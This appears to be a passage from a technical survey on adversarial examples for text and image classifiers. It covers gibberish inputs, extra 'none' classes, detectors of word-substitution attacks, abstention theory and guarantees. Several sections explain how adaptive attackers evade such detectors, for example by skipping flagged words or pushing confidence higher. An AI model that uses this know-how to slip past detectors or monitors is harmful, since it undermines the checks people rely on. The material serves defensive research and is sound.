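The ratio equals $d$ when $d$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network confidently assigns exponentially more images to each class than people would. They also infer that this explains adversarial examples, because if the set of images the network labels "cat" nearly fills the space, every photograph of a dog lies close to it.

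A classifier's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is 95% confident about one image, it is more than 90% confident about all images close enough to it. The set of images above 90% confidence therefore contains a small solid ball and, in the strict sense, has all 3,072 dimensions. This would be equally true of a perfect classifier, or of a person who can still recognise a cat through faint static, so full dimension in this sense is uninformative. The participation ratio measures dimension in a different sense, by how evenly the sampled images spread across directions.

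That spread depends heavily on where the sampling starts. Measured on a million images, pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1 + 3{,}072/10^6} \approx 3{,}063,$$

because chance makes the measured variances slightly unequal. The figure for the network is almost the same. For the larger ImageNet photographs, noise would score about 130,800 out of 150,528, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for a standard network. The search evidently stops so close to its starting point that the samples keep the spread of the noise.

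The finding is still remarkable because almost any noise image has a nearby image that the classifier confidently labels "cat". But it describes only the part of the set nearest to noise. A search that started from photographs would reach other members and might find a much lower ratio.

### Dimension, size and distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred at a random point of the image space. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is then

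$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{E})^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The sixths arise because the difference between two independent uniform numbers has variance $\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{6}$. Each of the $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid adds this full amount to the expected squared distance. Along the ellipsoid's directions, the random image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first $R$ of that distance.

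For $d = 10$ the formula gives a squared distance of about 510, close to the 512 expected between two random images. In a simulation at full dimension, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50. The formula gives only about 11 in that case because it treats a stretched ellipsoid as a sphere.

The ellipsoid must be large as well as high-dimensional to come close. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$, the squared distance is still about 468. Similarly, a small ball around a single photograph of a cat has full dimension but is far from almost everything. Even a squared distance of 50 is large by the standards of adversarial examples, since changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3.

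Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in accuracy under attack. As they had predicted, networks that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and those manifolds lay farther from random images. The most robust networks had participation ratios of around 250, and the squared distance from random images rose to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds. The sampled images looked like noise for most networks, but a few from the most robust ones were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

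The two results are less independent than they appear. When the search has to move farther from the noise, the samples lose more of the noise's spread, so a larger distance by itself tends to lower the participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also a problem, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while standard ones often exceed 95%. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set and forces the search to produce an exaggerated example of the class. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

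### A nonsense prompt as a control

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They searched for images that matched prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and for images that matched "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 in every case, and the results for the nonsense prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those for the real prompts.

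The spread of the accepted images therefore has little to do with the concept. This fits the idea that networks respond to vast numbers of meaningless images, but we would also expect it if the measurement mostly reflected the starting noise. Accepted images had to reach a similarity of 0.6, about twice what real photographs reach with simple prompts, so these sets contain few, if any, ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

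In the CLIP experiment, the model was not forced to choose a label. Its similarity scores do not have to sum to one across labels, so it could have given noise a low score for every prompt. A search still found noise with very high scores, which suggests that removing forced choice may not be enough to stop a model from accepting meaningless inputs.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem, with exponentially many gibberish sequences leading to any given next token, but they have not measured it. Cherepanova and Zou found some gibberish prompts of this kind, but their examples don't show how common such sequences are. Since text is discrete, counting these sequences would be more natural than measuring a dimension. One could give a classifier many random token strings and record how often its confidence exceeds 90%, then repeat this after allowing a search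 to change one token, two tokens and so on. This would estimate what fraction of strings the classifier labels confidently and how many token changes the rest would need.

### Adding a "none of these" class

One remedy is to add a label for inputs that fit no other, so that the softmax can assign their probability to it. But the classifier has to learn the new class from examples, and it learns only to tell those particular examples from natural ones.

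Random strings would be the easiest examples of "none" to generate, but they would barely help a classifier reject word swaps. Suppose half the training texts are natural and half are strings of 20 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Random drawing produces any particular string with a probability of about $10^{-94}$. An awkwardly altered review of the same length, with a perplexity of 200, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$ as natural text. The review is therefore about $10^{48}$ times more likely to be natural than random, so even an ideal classifier would not label it "none".

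Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with scrambled text. When they trained RoBERTa with an "invalid" class on all nine of their kinds of scrambling, it recognised between 95% and nearly 100% of new scrambled examples, depending on the task. Accuracy on normal text fell by about two points in the worst case. A simple threshold on the original model's confidence caught only 29% to 58%. The extra class worked less well on kinds of nonsense it had not seen, as these detection rates in per cent show:

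| Trained on | Shuffled | Half replaced at random | Half dropped | Assembled from phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 99.6 | 49.5 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| Half replaced at random | 49.2 | 99.1 | 19.3 | 65.2 |
| Half dropped | 94.4 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Assembled from phrases | 21.3 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

Dropping words gave the most transferable training examples of the four, perhaps because the results look most like real text. The results for graders are more hopeful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained a grader with 20,000 extra responses that consisted only of an opening sentence, all marked wrong. It then accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, none of which had appeared in training. Most of the ten were also openings of some kind, so they were fairly similar to the added training examples.

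Searching for inputs that evade the extra class tests it harder. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added their evolved images to the training data as a new "fooling" class, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 15 times, until the new class made up a quarter of the training data, and evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from simple digits. If so, an extra class works best when natural inputs have rich structure that the attacker's method cannot imitate, and fluent word swaps are a hard case because they preserve much of the structure of natural text.

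Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over all labels on noise images, which serves much the same purpose as a "none" class. One version used random noise, and the other used a search to alter each noise image to make the network as confident as possible before training on it. The table gives a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in per cent, where 10 is the minimum.

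| Input | Ordinary training | Random noise added | Searched noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Photographs of other objects | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered by a search | 100 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Test photographs altered by a search | 100 | 100 | 63.3 |

Training on random noise protected against random noise and almost nothing else. Training on noise found by search gave much broader protection, but it did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Adversarial photographs ended up with lower confidence on average, but confidence distinguished them from unaltered ones barely better than guessing.

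Experiments on text also show that the search matters. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about questions shortened by input reduction, with no real loss of accuracy. Input reduction then left about five words of a question instead of two, and people found the shortened questions easier to answer. Training on questions shortened at random did not produce these improvements.

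In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained to be uncertain on examples just outside the data could still be arbitrarily confident farther away.

No finite collection can represent every stray input, and theory confirms that this is an obstacle. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no method can learn to reliably detect inputs from unknown classes, though they note that the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection becomes learnable in several of these settings under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case.

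To handle word-substitution attacks with an extra "none of these" class, the classifier would have to be trained on attacked reviews. Most attacked reviews still have a correct label, so "none of these" would be a wrong answer, though less harmful than the opposite sentiment. The extra class suits scrambled sentences and one-word questions, where the problem is that the model must choose an answer even when none fits.

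## Detectors that flag suspicious text

A detector leaves the classifier's set of labels unchanged and adds a separate yes-or-no test. It computes a suspicion score for each text and flags any text whose score passes a threshold. The operator can then reject the flagged text, clean it up or send it to a person.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more natural texts. Researchers therefore often report the detection rate (the share of attacks caught) at a threshold that flags 10% of natural texts. They also report the AUC, as in the *GeoDetect* experiments. Random flagging would give a detection rate of 10% and an AUC of 50%.

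### Density of internal features

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, flag texts whose embeddings are improbable for natural text. They take the vector $z$ of 768 numbers that BERT passes to its final layer and fit a normal distribution to the training vectors of each class $k$:

$$\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^T \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| + \text{constant},$$

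where $\mu_k$ is the average vector and $\Sigma_k$ records how the vectors vary around it. A new text's score is its density under the class that the classifier predicts.

A simple fit is unreliable because the distance formula divides by the variance in each direction, which was sometimes as small as $10^{-12}$. An error of 0.001 in such a direction adds $(0.001)^2/10^{-12}$, or a million, to the squared distance, whereas a typical text adds about 1 per direction. Yoo and colleagues therefore first reduce each vector to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, a method that finds the main patterns of variation, including curved ones. They then fit the distribution to the most tightly packed half of the training vectors, so that outliers do not stretch it.

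They also published a benchmark with four attacks, four datasets and four classifiers. The attacks are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, which is TextFooler with the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues proposed. Density estimation had a higher AUC than the other detection methods in 29 of 30 comparisons. With BERT on IMDB, its AUC was between 95.2% and 98.7%. It did much worse on the short sentences of SST-2, where it caught only 48% to 66% of attacks on BERT.

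These results support the off-manifold conjecture less than they seem to. Ordinary PCA, which discards the minor directions, gave an AUC of 95.2% for TextFooler on IMDB, slightly better than the 94.5% from a simple fit in all 768 directions. So most of the usable signal was in directions where natural reviews vary a lot, although estimation errors could have hidden more signal in the other directions.

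Yoo and colleagues excluded attacks that failed to change the label from their main tests. When they included them, results for BAE and TF-adj fell sharply. Some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, so no detector could reliably catch them. But the drop also fits the idea that attacked reviews stand out because they have landed in the gap between two clusters. A failed attack has not crossed that gap, so it would stand out less.

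The natural texts also include reviews the classifier gets wrong, about 8% of the IMDB set, so a threshold that flags 10% of natural reviews could in principle flag all of these errors. As with Nguyen and Luu's distances, the detector may be finding unreliable labels in general.

### The residue of a word swap

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested whether detectors designed for images also work on text. Their own detector is a linear classifier applied to the embedding $h$ of the whole text:

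$$P(\text{attacked} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. They trained its 769 adjustable numbers on natural texts and attacked copies of them, so this detector needs examples of attacks in advance.

The reasoning behind the detector is that a trained classifier compresses the information it needs into the few directions in which embeddings vary most, so the embeddings of natural texts should have only small components in the other directions. An attack has to change the embedding along the main directions to flip the label, but because the altered text is unusual, its components in the other directions are probably larger too. Results for a classifier of emotions in tweets fitted this explanation, since the classifier's accuracy depended on the first few directions, while the detector worked best with roughly the fifth to the tenth.

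Raina and Gales measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Half of the test texts were attacked, so flagging everything would score 0.67. The residue detector scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on five tasks and came first on four of them. Perplexity scored between 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than flagging everything. But the attacks were heavy, changing up to 40 words in a news item, and lighter edits would probably leave less residue.

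They then compared the residue detector with Mahalanobis distance, an image method that resembles the simple density fit above:

| Input and attack | Residue | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, three words swapped | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Tweets, word embeddings shifted slightly | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Images with four brightness levels, 200 pixel values changed | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary images, all pixels shifted slightly | 0.68 | 0.72 |

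The results depend more on whether the attacker can make arbitrarily small changes than on whether the input is text or an image. Word swaps moved the tweets' input embeddings about nine times as far as the slight continuous shifts did. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attack on it tends to leave a larger trace. However, the discrete changes in this experiment were also the larger ones, so a large continuous change might leave a similar trace.

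Local intrinsic dimension was less accurate at detecting adversarial text than adversarial images. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) estimated it at each of BERT's 12 layers and trained a classifier on the 12 estimates. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 77% over six tests in which guessing would give 50%. For images, most reported accuracies were near or above 90%.

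Another of their detectors comes close to testing the conjecture directly, because it uses the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label, measured in the embeddings of four language models. It was 95.1% accurate on film reviews that the attacker had reworded by translating them into another language and back. When the attacker swapped words instead, it was 75.6% accurate on film reviews and only 63.2% on sentence pairs. The natural sentence pairs came from different kinds of source than the training pairs, so they too may have been far from the training data.

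### Masking words and filling them in

Some detectors alter the text and check whether the label survives. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, hide each word in turn and let RoBERTa fill the gap with its three best guesses. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ guesses per word, the score is the share of the rewritten texts $u_{ij}$ that keep the original label:

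$$S(x) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[f(u_{ij}) = f(x)\big].$$

Natural texts usually score close to 1, and the system flags texts with low scores. Against TextFooler attacks on BERT, it was 98.3% accurate on AG News, 94.6% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2, in tests with equal numbers of natural and attacked texts.

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with the off-manifold conjecture. They argue that masking a word pushes any text off the manifold, and filling the gap moves it back on. A natural text was on the manifold to begin with, but an attacked text was not, so moving it onto the manifold often changes its label.

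A control experiment by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. When they left the gaps unfilled, accuracy fell by only about 1 to 5 points, and on AG News with BERT and TextFooler it was still 96.1%. A news item containing a mask symbol is less natural than the original, so this version doesn't move the text back to the manifold. Most of the signal must come from removing a word that the attack depends on. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler is easy to detect because it leaves texts close to the decision boundary, where losing one word is often enough to restore the label.

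The method is also slow, since a 43-word news item requires 129 rewrites and the classifier must label each one. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* reduces the number of rewrites by masking only the words with the largest gradients, which are the ones that most affect the classifier's output. It reports equal or better detection, but the defender needs access to the classifier's internals.

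### Finding words that look replaced

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model whose original training was already close to the task. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, has two parts. A generator replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a discriminator learns to tell which tokens are replacements. A word-substitution attack also replaces tokens, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training. For a text $x$ and a classifier $f$, their method has four steps:

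1. The discriminator estimates the probability $p_i$ that each token $x_i$ is a replacement.
2. The system masks the $k = 5$ tokens with the highest probabilities, producing a masked text $x^m$.
3. The classifier labels both versions. If $c$ is its label for the original text, the score is the squared change in confidence, $S = (f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c)^2$.
4. The system flags the text if $S$ exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

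In one news item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier labelled the original as science and technology with 97% confidence and the altered version as world news with 54% confidence. The discriminator flagged most of the replacement text, along with the unaltered word "chief" in the headline. With these tokens masked, the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. At most 4% could remain for world news, so the score was at least $(0.54-0.04)^2 = 0.25$, well above the threshold.

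The detector does not need to find every swapped word. In one sports item, an attack swapped about a dozen words, producing phrases such as "won the gold decorating". The detector missed several of them, but the classifier still gave the correct label with 98% confidence.

The following table gives detection rates in per cent, with the threshold set to flag 10% of natural texts. The word-frequency method, from 2021, replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes enough. Yoo and colleagues developed the density method.

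| Texts | Attack | Perplexity | Word frequency | Density | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| AG News | PWWS | 66.2 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 98.1 |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0 | 65.0 | 89.6 | 98.1 |
| AG News | TF-adj | 31.4 | 64.1 | 92.2 | 100 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 43.9 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 33.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 98.1 |
| IMDB | BAE | 23.7 | 62.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
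| IMDB | TF-adj | 24.6 | 72.6 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 37.6 | 88.9 | 83.8 | 97.6 |
| Yelp | BAE | 17.8 | 62.4 | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 13.9 | 79.7 | 92.1 | 100 |

Perplexity works well on gibberish prompts but badly here, because a long review dilutes the effect of a few odd words. A token that becomes 1,000 times less probable raises the perplexity of a 150-token review by only about 5%. Against TF-adj on Yelp, perplexity caught barely more attacks than random flagging would. Word-frequency detection does best against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary the detector can also use to undo the substitutions. It does worst against BAE, whose replacements come from BERT and need not be rare.

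RTD-Guard checks each token separately, so a long text does not dilute the evidence. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for a method that deletes each word in turn.

Zhu and colleagues also explain that masking the most influential words works less well because these words carry the sentiment in a natural review. Masking several of them changes the classifier's confidence and raises a false alarm. The tokens that the discriminator ranks highest in natural text are mostly names, rare words and connecting words, which matter less to the label.

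The high detection rates show that many swaps are odd in context, even when the whole text has ordinary perplexity. How much of the signal comes from this oddness is unclear, because the final score measures how easily the label changes, and the label changes easily for any text near the decision boundary. Masking five random words instead would help separate the two effects. The tests also cover only BERT classifiers and fairly long texts. In a typical 16-word SST-2 sentence, masking five tokens would remove nearly a third of the text and might change the label even without an attack.

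### Attacked text and text from another source

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, whether or not anyone designed it to deceive. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, tested out-of-distribution and adversarial texts on the same classifiers. For a classifier trained on IMDB, for example, the out-of-distribution texts were news items, short film-review sentences and Yelp reviews. Chiang and Lee fitted normal distributions to the embeddings of natural text at each of the 12 layers and measured how improbable the other texts were under those distributions.

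Out-of-distribution texts stood out from the first layer onward, and the second layer separated them best. Attacked texts looked ordinary for about nine layers and became distinct only in the last three. This difference is plausible because an attacked review keeps at least three quarters of its original words, whereas a news item has a different vocabulary. The late separation also means that the network's processing moves the attacked review away from natural ones. The later layers are closest to the final label, so the change there could again be a move into the gap between classes.

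The classifier's confidence was usually low for attacked texts but could be high or low for out-of-distribution texts. For example, a news-topic classifier was often confident about sentences from film reviews.

Chiang and Lee therefore recommend handling out-of-distribution and attacked texts differently. An out-of-distribution text may have no correct label, so the system should decline to label it. An attacked text usually has a correct label, so the system can try to undo the changes and classify it again, and can also warn the operator. Their detector first uses the second layer to remove out-of-distribution texts, with an AUC between 86% and 100%, and then flags the remaining texts that have low confidence.

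However, out-of-distribution text can still fit one of the classifier's labels, so declining all of it would throw away correct predictions. For example, the detector separated Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews with an AUC of 96%, yet a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews could probably label many restaurant reviews correctly.

Low confidence alone was a surprisingly good sign of an attack. The table compares its AUC (in per cent) with that of the density method on texts from the same benchmark. The two experiments used different random samples, so small differences mean little.

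| Attack | IMDB, density | IMDB, confidence | AG News, density | AG News, confidence | SST-2, density | SST-2, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.7 | 98 | 96.9 | 97 | 87.7 | 90 |
| PWWS | 95.2 | 98 | 95.4 | 94 | 86.6 | 88 |
| BAE | 96.9 | 97 | 96.9 | 89 | 81.0 | 75 |

For detecting TextFooler and PWWS attacks, a density model of natural embeddings adds almost nothing beyond the classifier's confidence. This is strong evidence that detectors catch these attacks mainly because the attacks stop near the decision boundary. The density model did better than confidence against BAE on two of the three datasets, and much better against TF-adj on IMDB (98.7% versus 82% for confidence). Some attacked texts therefore have unusual embeddings even when the classifier is confident.

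### When attacks are rare

Most of these experiments used about as many attacked texts as natural ones. When attacks are rarer, most flags can be false alarms, as with the perplexity filters. Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacks, and that a detector catches 90% of them and flags 10% of natural texts. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 natural texts, so the share of flags that are correct is

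$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8.3\%.$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9.2%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct. A detection rate measured at 10% false alarms is therefore a poor predictor of a detector's performance where attacks are rare.

Yoo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. For TF-adj attacks on IMDB, changing the mix to about one attack for every nine natural reviews lowered the F1 score from 95.0% to 73.7%, although the detector still caught 98.8% of the attacks.

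The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged text. If it rejects every flagged text, the detector in the example blocks 11 natural texts for each attack it stops. If it masks the suspicious words and classifies the text again, many natural texts would keep their label and their authors would notice nothing. Research from 2025 found that attackers can also deliberately provoke false alarms on text that the classifier labels correctly.

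### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector has to flip the label while keeping the suspicion score low. Raina and Gales tested this by making their attack reject any word that the residue detector would flag. On IMDB, the share of correctly labelled reviews that the attack could flip fell from 70% to 19%, and the drop was similar on the other classification tasks. The attack only skipped flagged words, so a search designed around the detector might find more ways to flip labels undetected.

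Detectors have performed worse on images, where adaptive attacks reduced the nearest-neighbour version of *GeoDetect* to near chance on two models. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier attack had defeated detection based on local intrinsic dimension for images, and suggest testing whether this also happens with text.

For masked language models, Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would be difficult, but they do not test one. The attacker would need a misleading text that keeps its wrong label when the language model rewrites it. They reason that such a text would have to lie on the manifold of natural text, and that this conflicts with the attacker's aim. The argument assumes that misleading texts lie off the manifold, but the fluent attacks described earlier suggest that some lie on it. So do the natural texts that a classifier mislabels in ordinary use.

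Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the detector relies on internal features but cannot see its parameters. This attacker keeps swapping words until the classifier is 90% confident in the wrong label. With BERT on IMDB, the detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for TextFooler and from 95.2% to 92.4% for PWWS. Adjusting BERT with 80 texts from ordinary attacks recovered part of the loss.

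These losses are much smaller than those in *ADDMU*, where continuing the attack made two leading detectors perform worse than random guessing. A confidence of 90% is unusually low for BERT, which classifies most natural reviews with nearly 100% confidence, so many of these texts may have remained in the gap between clusters. When Yoo and colleagues continued the attack to 99% confidence, it evaded the density detector. The resulting texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals.

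An attacker who pushes a text further into the wrong cluster can thus make its wording more suspicious. For PWWS, the AUC of the word-frequency method rose slightly at 90% confidence, from 90.8% to 92.2%. Checking both internal features and the words would make this attack harder. Neither check would stop an attacker who found a fluent review that the classifier confidently mislabels.

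## What can be guaranteed when a classifier may abstain

Experiments with detectors cover only the attacks tried, while a theorem can cover every attack of a given kind if its assumptions about the data and the classifier hold. Theorems about abstention also compare classifiers that must answer with classifiers that may abstain, which can help show how much of the vulnerability to attack comes from requiring an answer.

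### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs $\lambda$. If the most probable label has probability $p_{\max}$, giving that label has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

$$p_{\max} < 1 - \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the classifier abstains below 90% confidence. If it gives a lukewarm review a 60% chance of being positive, answering has an expected loss of 0.4, so it abstains. But it answers when it labels a meaningless string positive with 99% confidence, because the expected loss is then only 0.01. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the classifier abstains on about half of natural inputs, including the most typical ones at −1 and +1, yet answers on the remote input at 10.

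Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities it uses are correct for the inputs that arrive, but an attacker can supply inputs for which they are wrong. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. They instead train a separate rejector together with the classifier. Joint training helps with difficult natural texts, but a rejector that sees only natural texts in training is never penalised for accepting strings that nobody would write.

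*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could have more than one label, from novelty rejection, for inputs with little or no training data near them. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. Conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of labels with a known error rate, can handle both. For each label, it measures how strange the input would be with that label and finds the share of examples that are at least as strange. It keeps every label for which this share exceeds a chosen level $\varepsilon$. With two possible labels, the classifier answers only if exactly one is kept. It rejects the input as ambiguous if both are kept and as novel if neither is.

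The set of labels omits the correct one with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the data distribution. An empty set always omits it and a set with both labels never does, so the error rate among the answers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{no label})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, 1% of the sets are empty and 70% contain one label, then 5.7% of the answers are wrong. But the guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. A text an attacker has chosen for its effect breaks this condition. Novelty rejection also depends on how the defender measures strangeness. If the measure is low confidence, a remote input that the classifier labels with near-certain confidence won't be rejected.

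### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier it can be to flag an altered input than to find its correct label when the attacker can make only small changes. In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject inputs. It is robust for a natural input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives it the label of $x$.

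Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, it searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

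To see why this works, suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat x$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so any label it gives to $x'$ must be the correct label of $x$. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

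The new classifier needs no extra training data, but it must search the whole neighbourhood, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for a neural network that classifies images. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because robust image classifiers have seemed to be limited more by data than by computing power.

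He used the theorem to check published claims for 14 image detectors. In 12 cases, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75% accuracy under attack, when the best classifier reached 30% against attacks of the same size. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. The detection rates for text in the previous section also come mainly from fixed attacks, so they don't establish the kind of robustness the theorem requires.

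A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Results for image defences with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for pixel changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes up to twice as large (8/255).

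If computational limits are ignored, the option to reject can at most double the size of change that a classifier withstands. Having to choose a label therefore explains only part of the weakness to small changes. The theorem does not establish this limit for gibberish, which has no correct label to recover.

### Searching through word swaps

Text is discrete, so for short texts and small attacks the search is finite and sometimes practical. Suppose a review has 20 words, and each word belongs to a group of 51 interchangeable words, which gives it 50 alternatives. The distance between two reviews is the number of positions at which they differ. A detector that is robust to four swaps then yields a classifier that is robust to two. If the detector rejects a review, the classifier may have to check every version within two swaps:

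$$1 + 20 \times 50 + \binom{20}{2} \times 50^2 = 1 + 1{,}000 + 475{,}000 = 476{,}001.$$

This would take nearly two hours for one review in the worst case at the speed of RTD-Guard, which handled about 70 news items a second. That is too slow for a busy website but fast enough for a researcher who wants to test a detector's claims on a few hundred short reviews. The time needed rises steeply with the length of the review. Nguyen and Luu allowed about 31 swaps in an average IMDB review of 314 words, and even half of that, 15 swaps, gives more than $10^{50}$ versions to check.

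The calculation assumes that the groups are fixed and do not overlap, so any word in a group can replace any other. Real lists of synonyms can overlap. "Fair" can replace "just", and "pale" can replace "fair", but "pale" cannot replace "just". If the attacker makes the first replacement and the search makes the second, the result is a text the attacker could not have produced from the original. The detector's guarantee does not cover that text, so the proof fails. Paraphrase attacks have the same problem, because scores for similarity of meaning often do not satisfy the triangle inequality.

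The groups must also preserve the label. If a natural positive review were within four swaps of a natural negative one, no detector could be robust for both, since it would have to accept both and give them different labels.

### Test inputs from any source

An attacker may write a new text from scratch, as in *NaturalAdversaries*, rather than slightly change a natural one. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds however strange the test inputs are. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from the natural distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution $Q$. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer.

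The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of classifiers the learner chooses from, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label some set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner refuses at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of natural inputs, and at most a share $2\epsilon^*$ of inputs from $Q$ are both accepted and mislabelled, where

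$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8 d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

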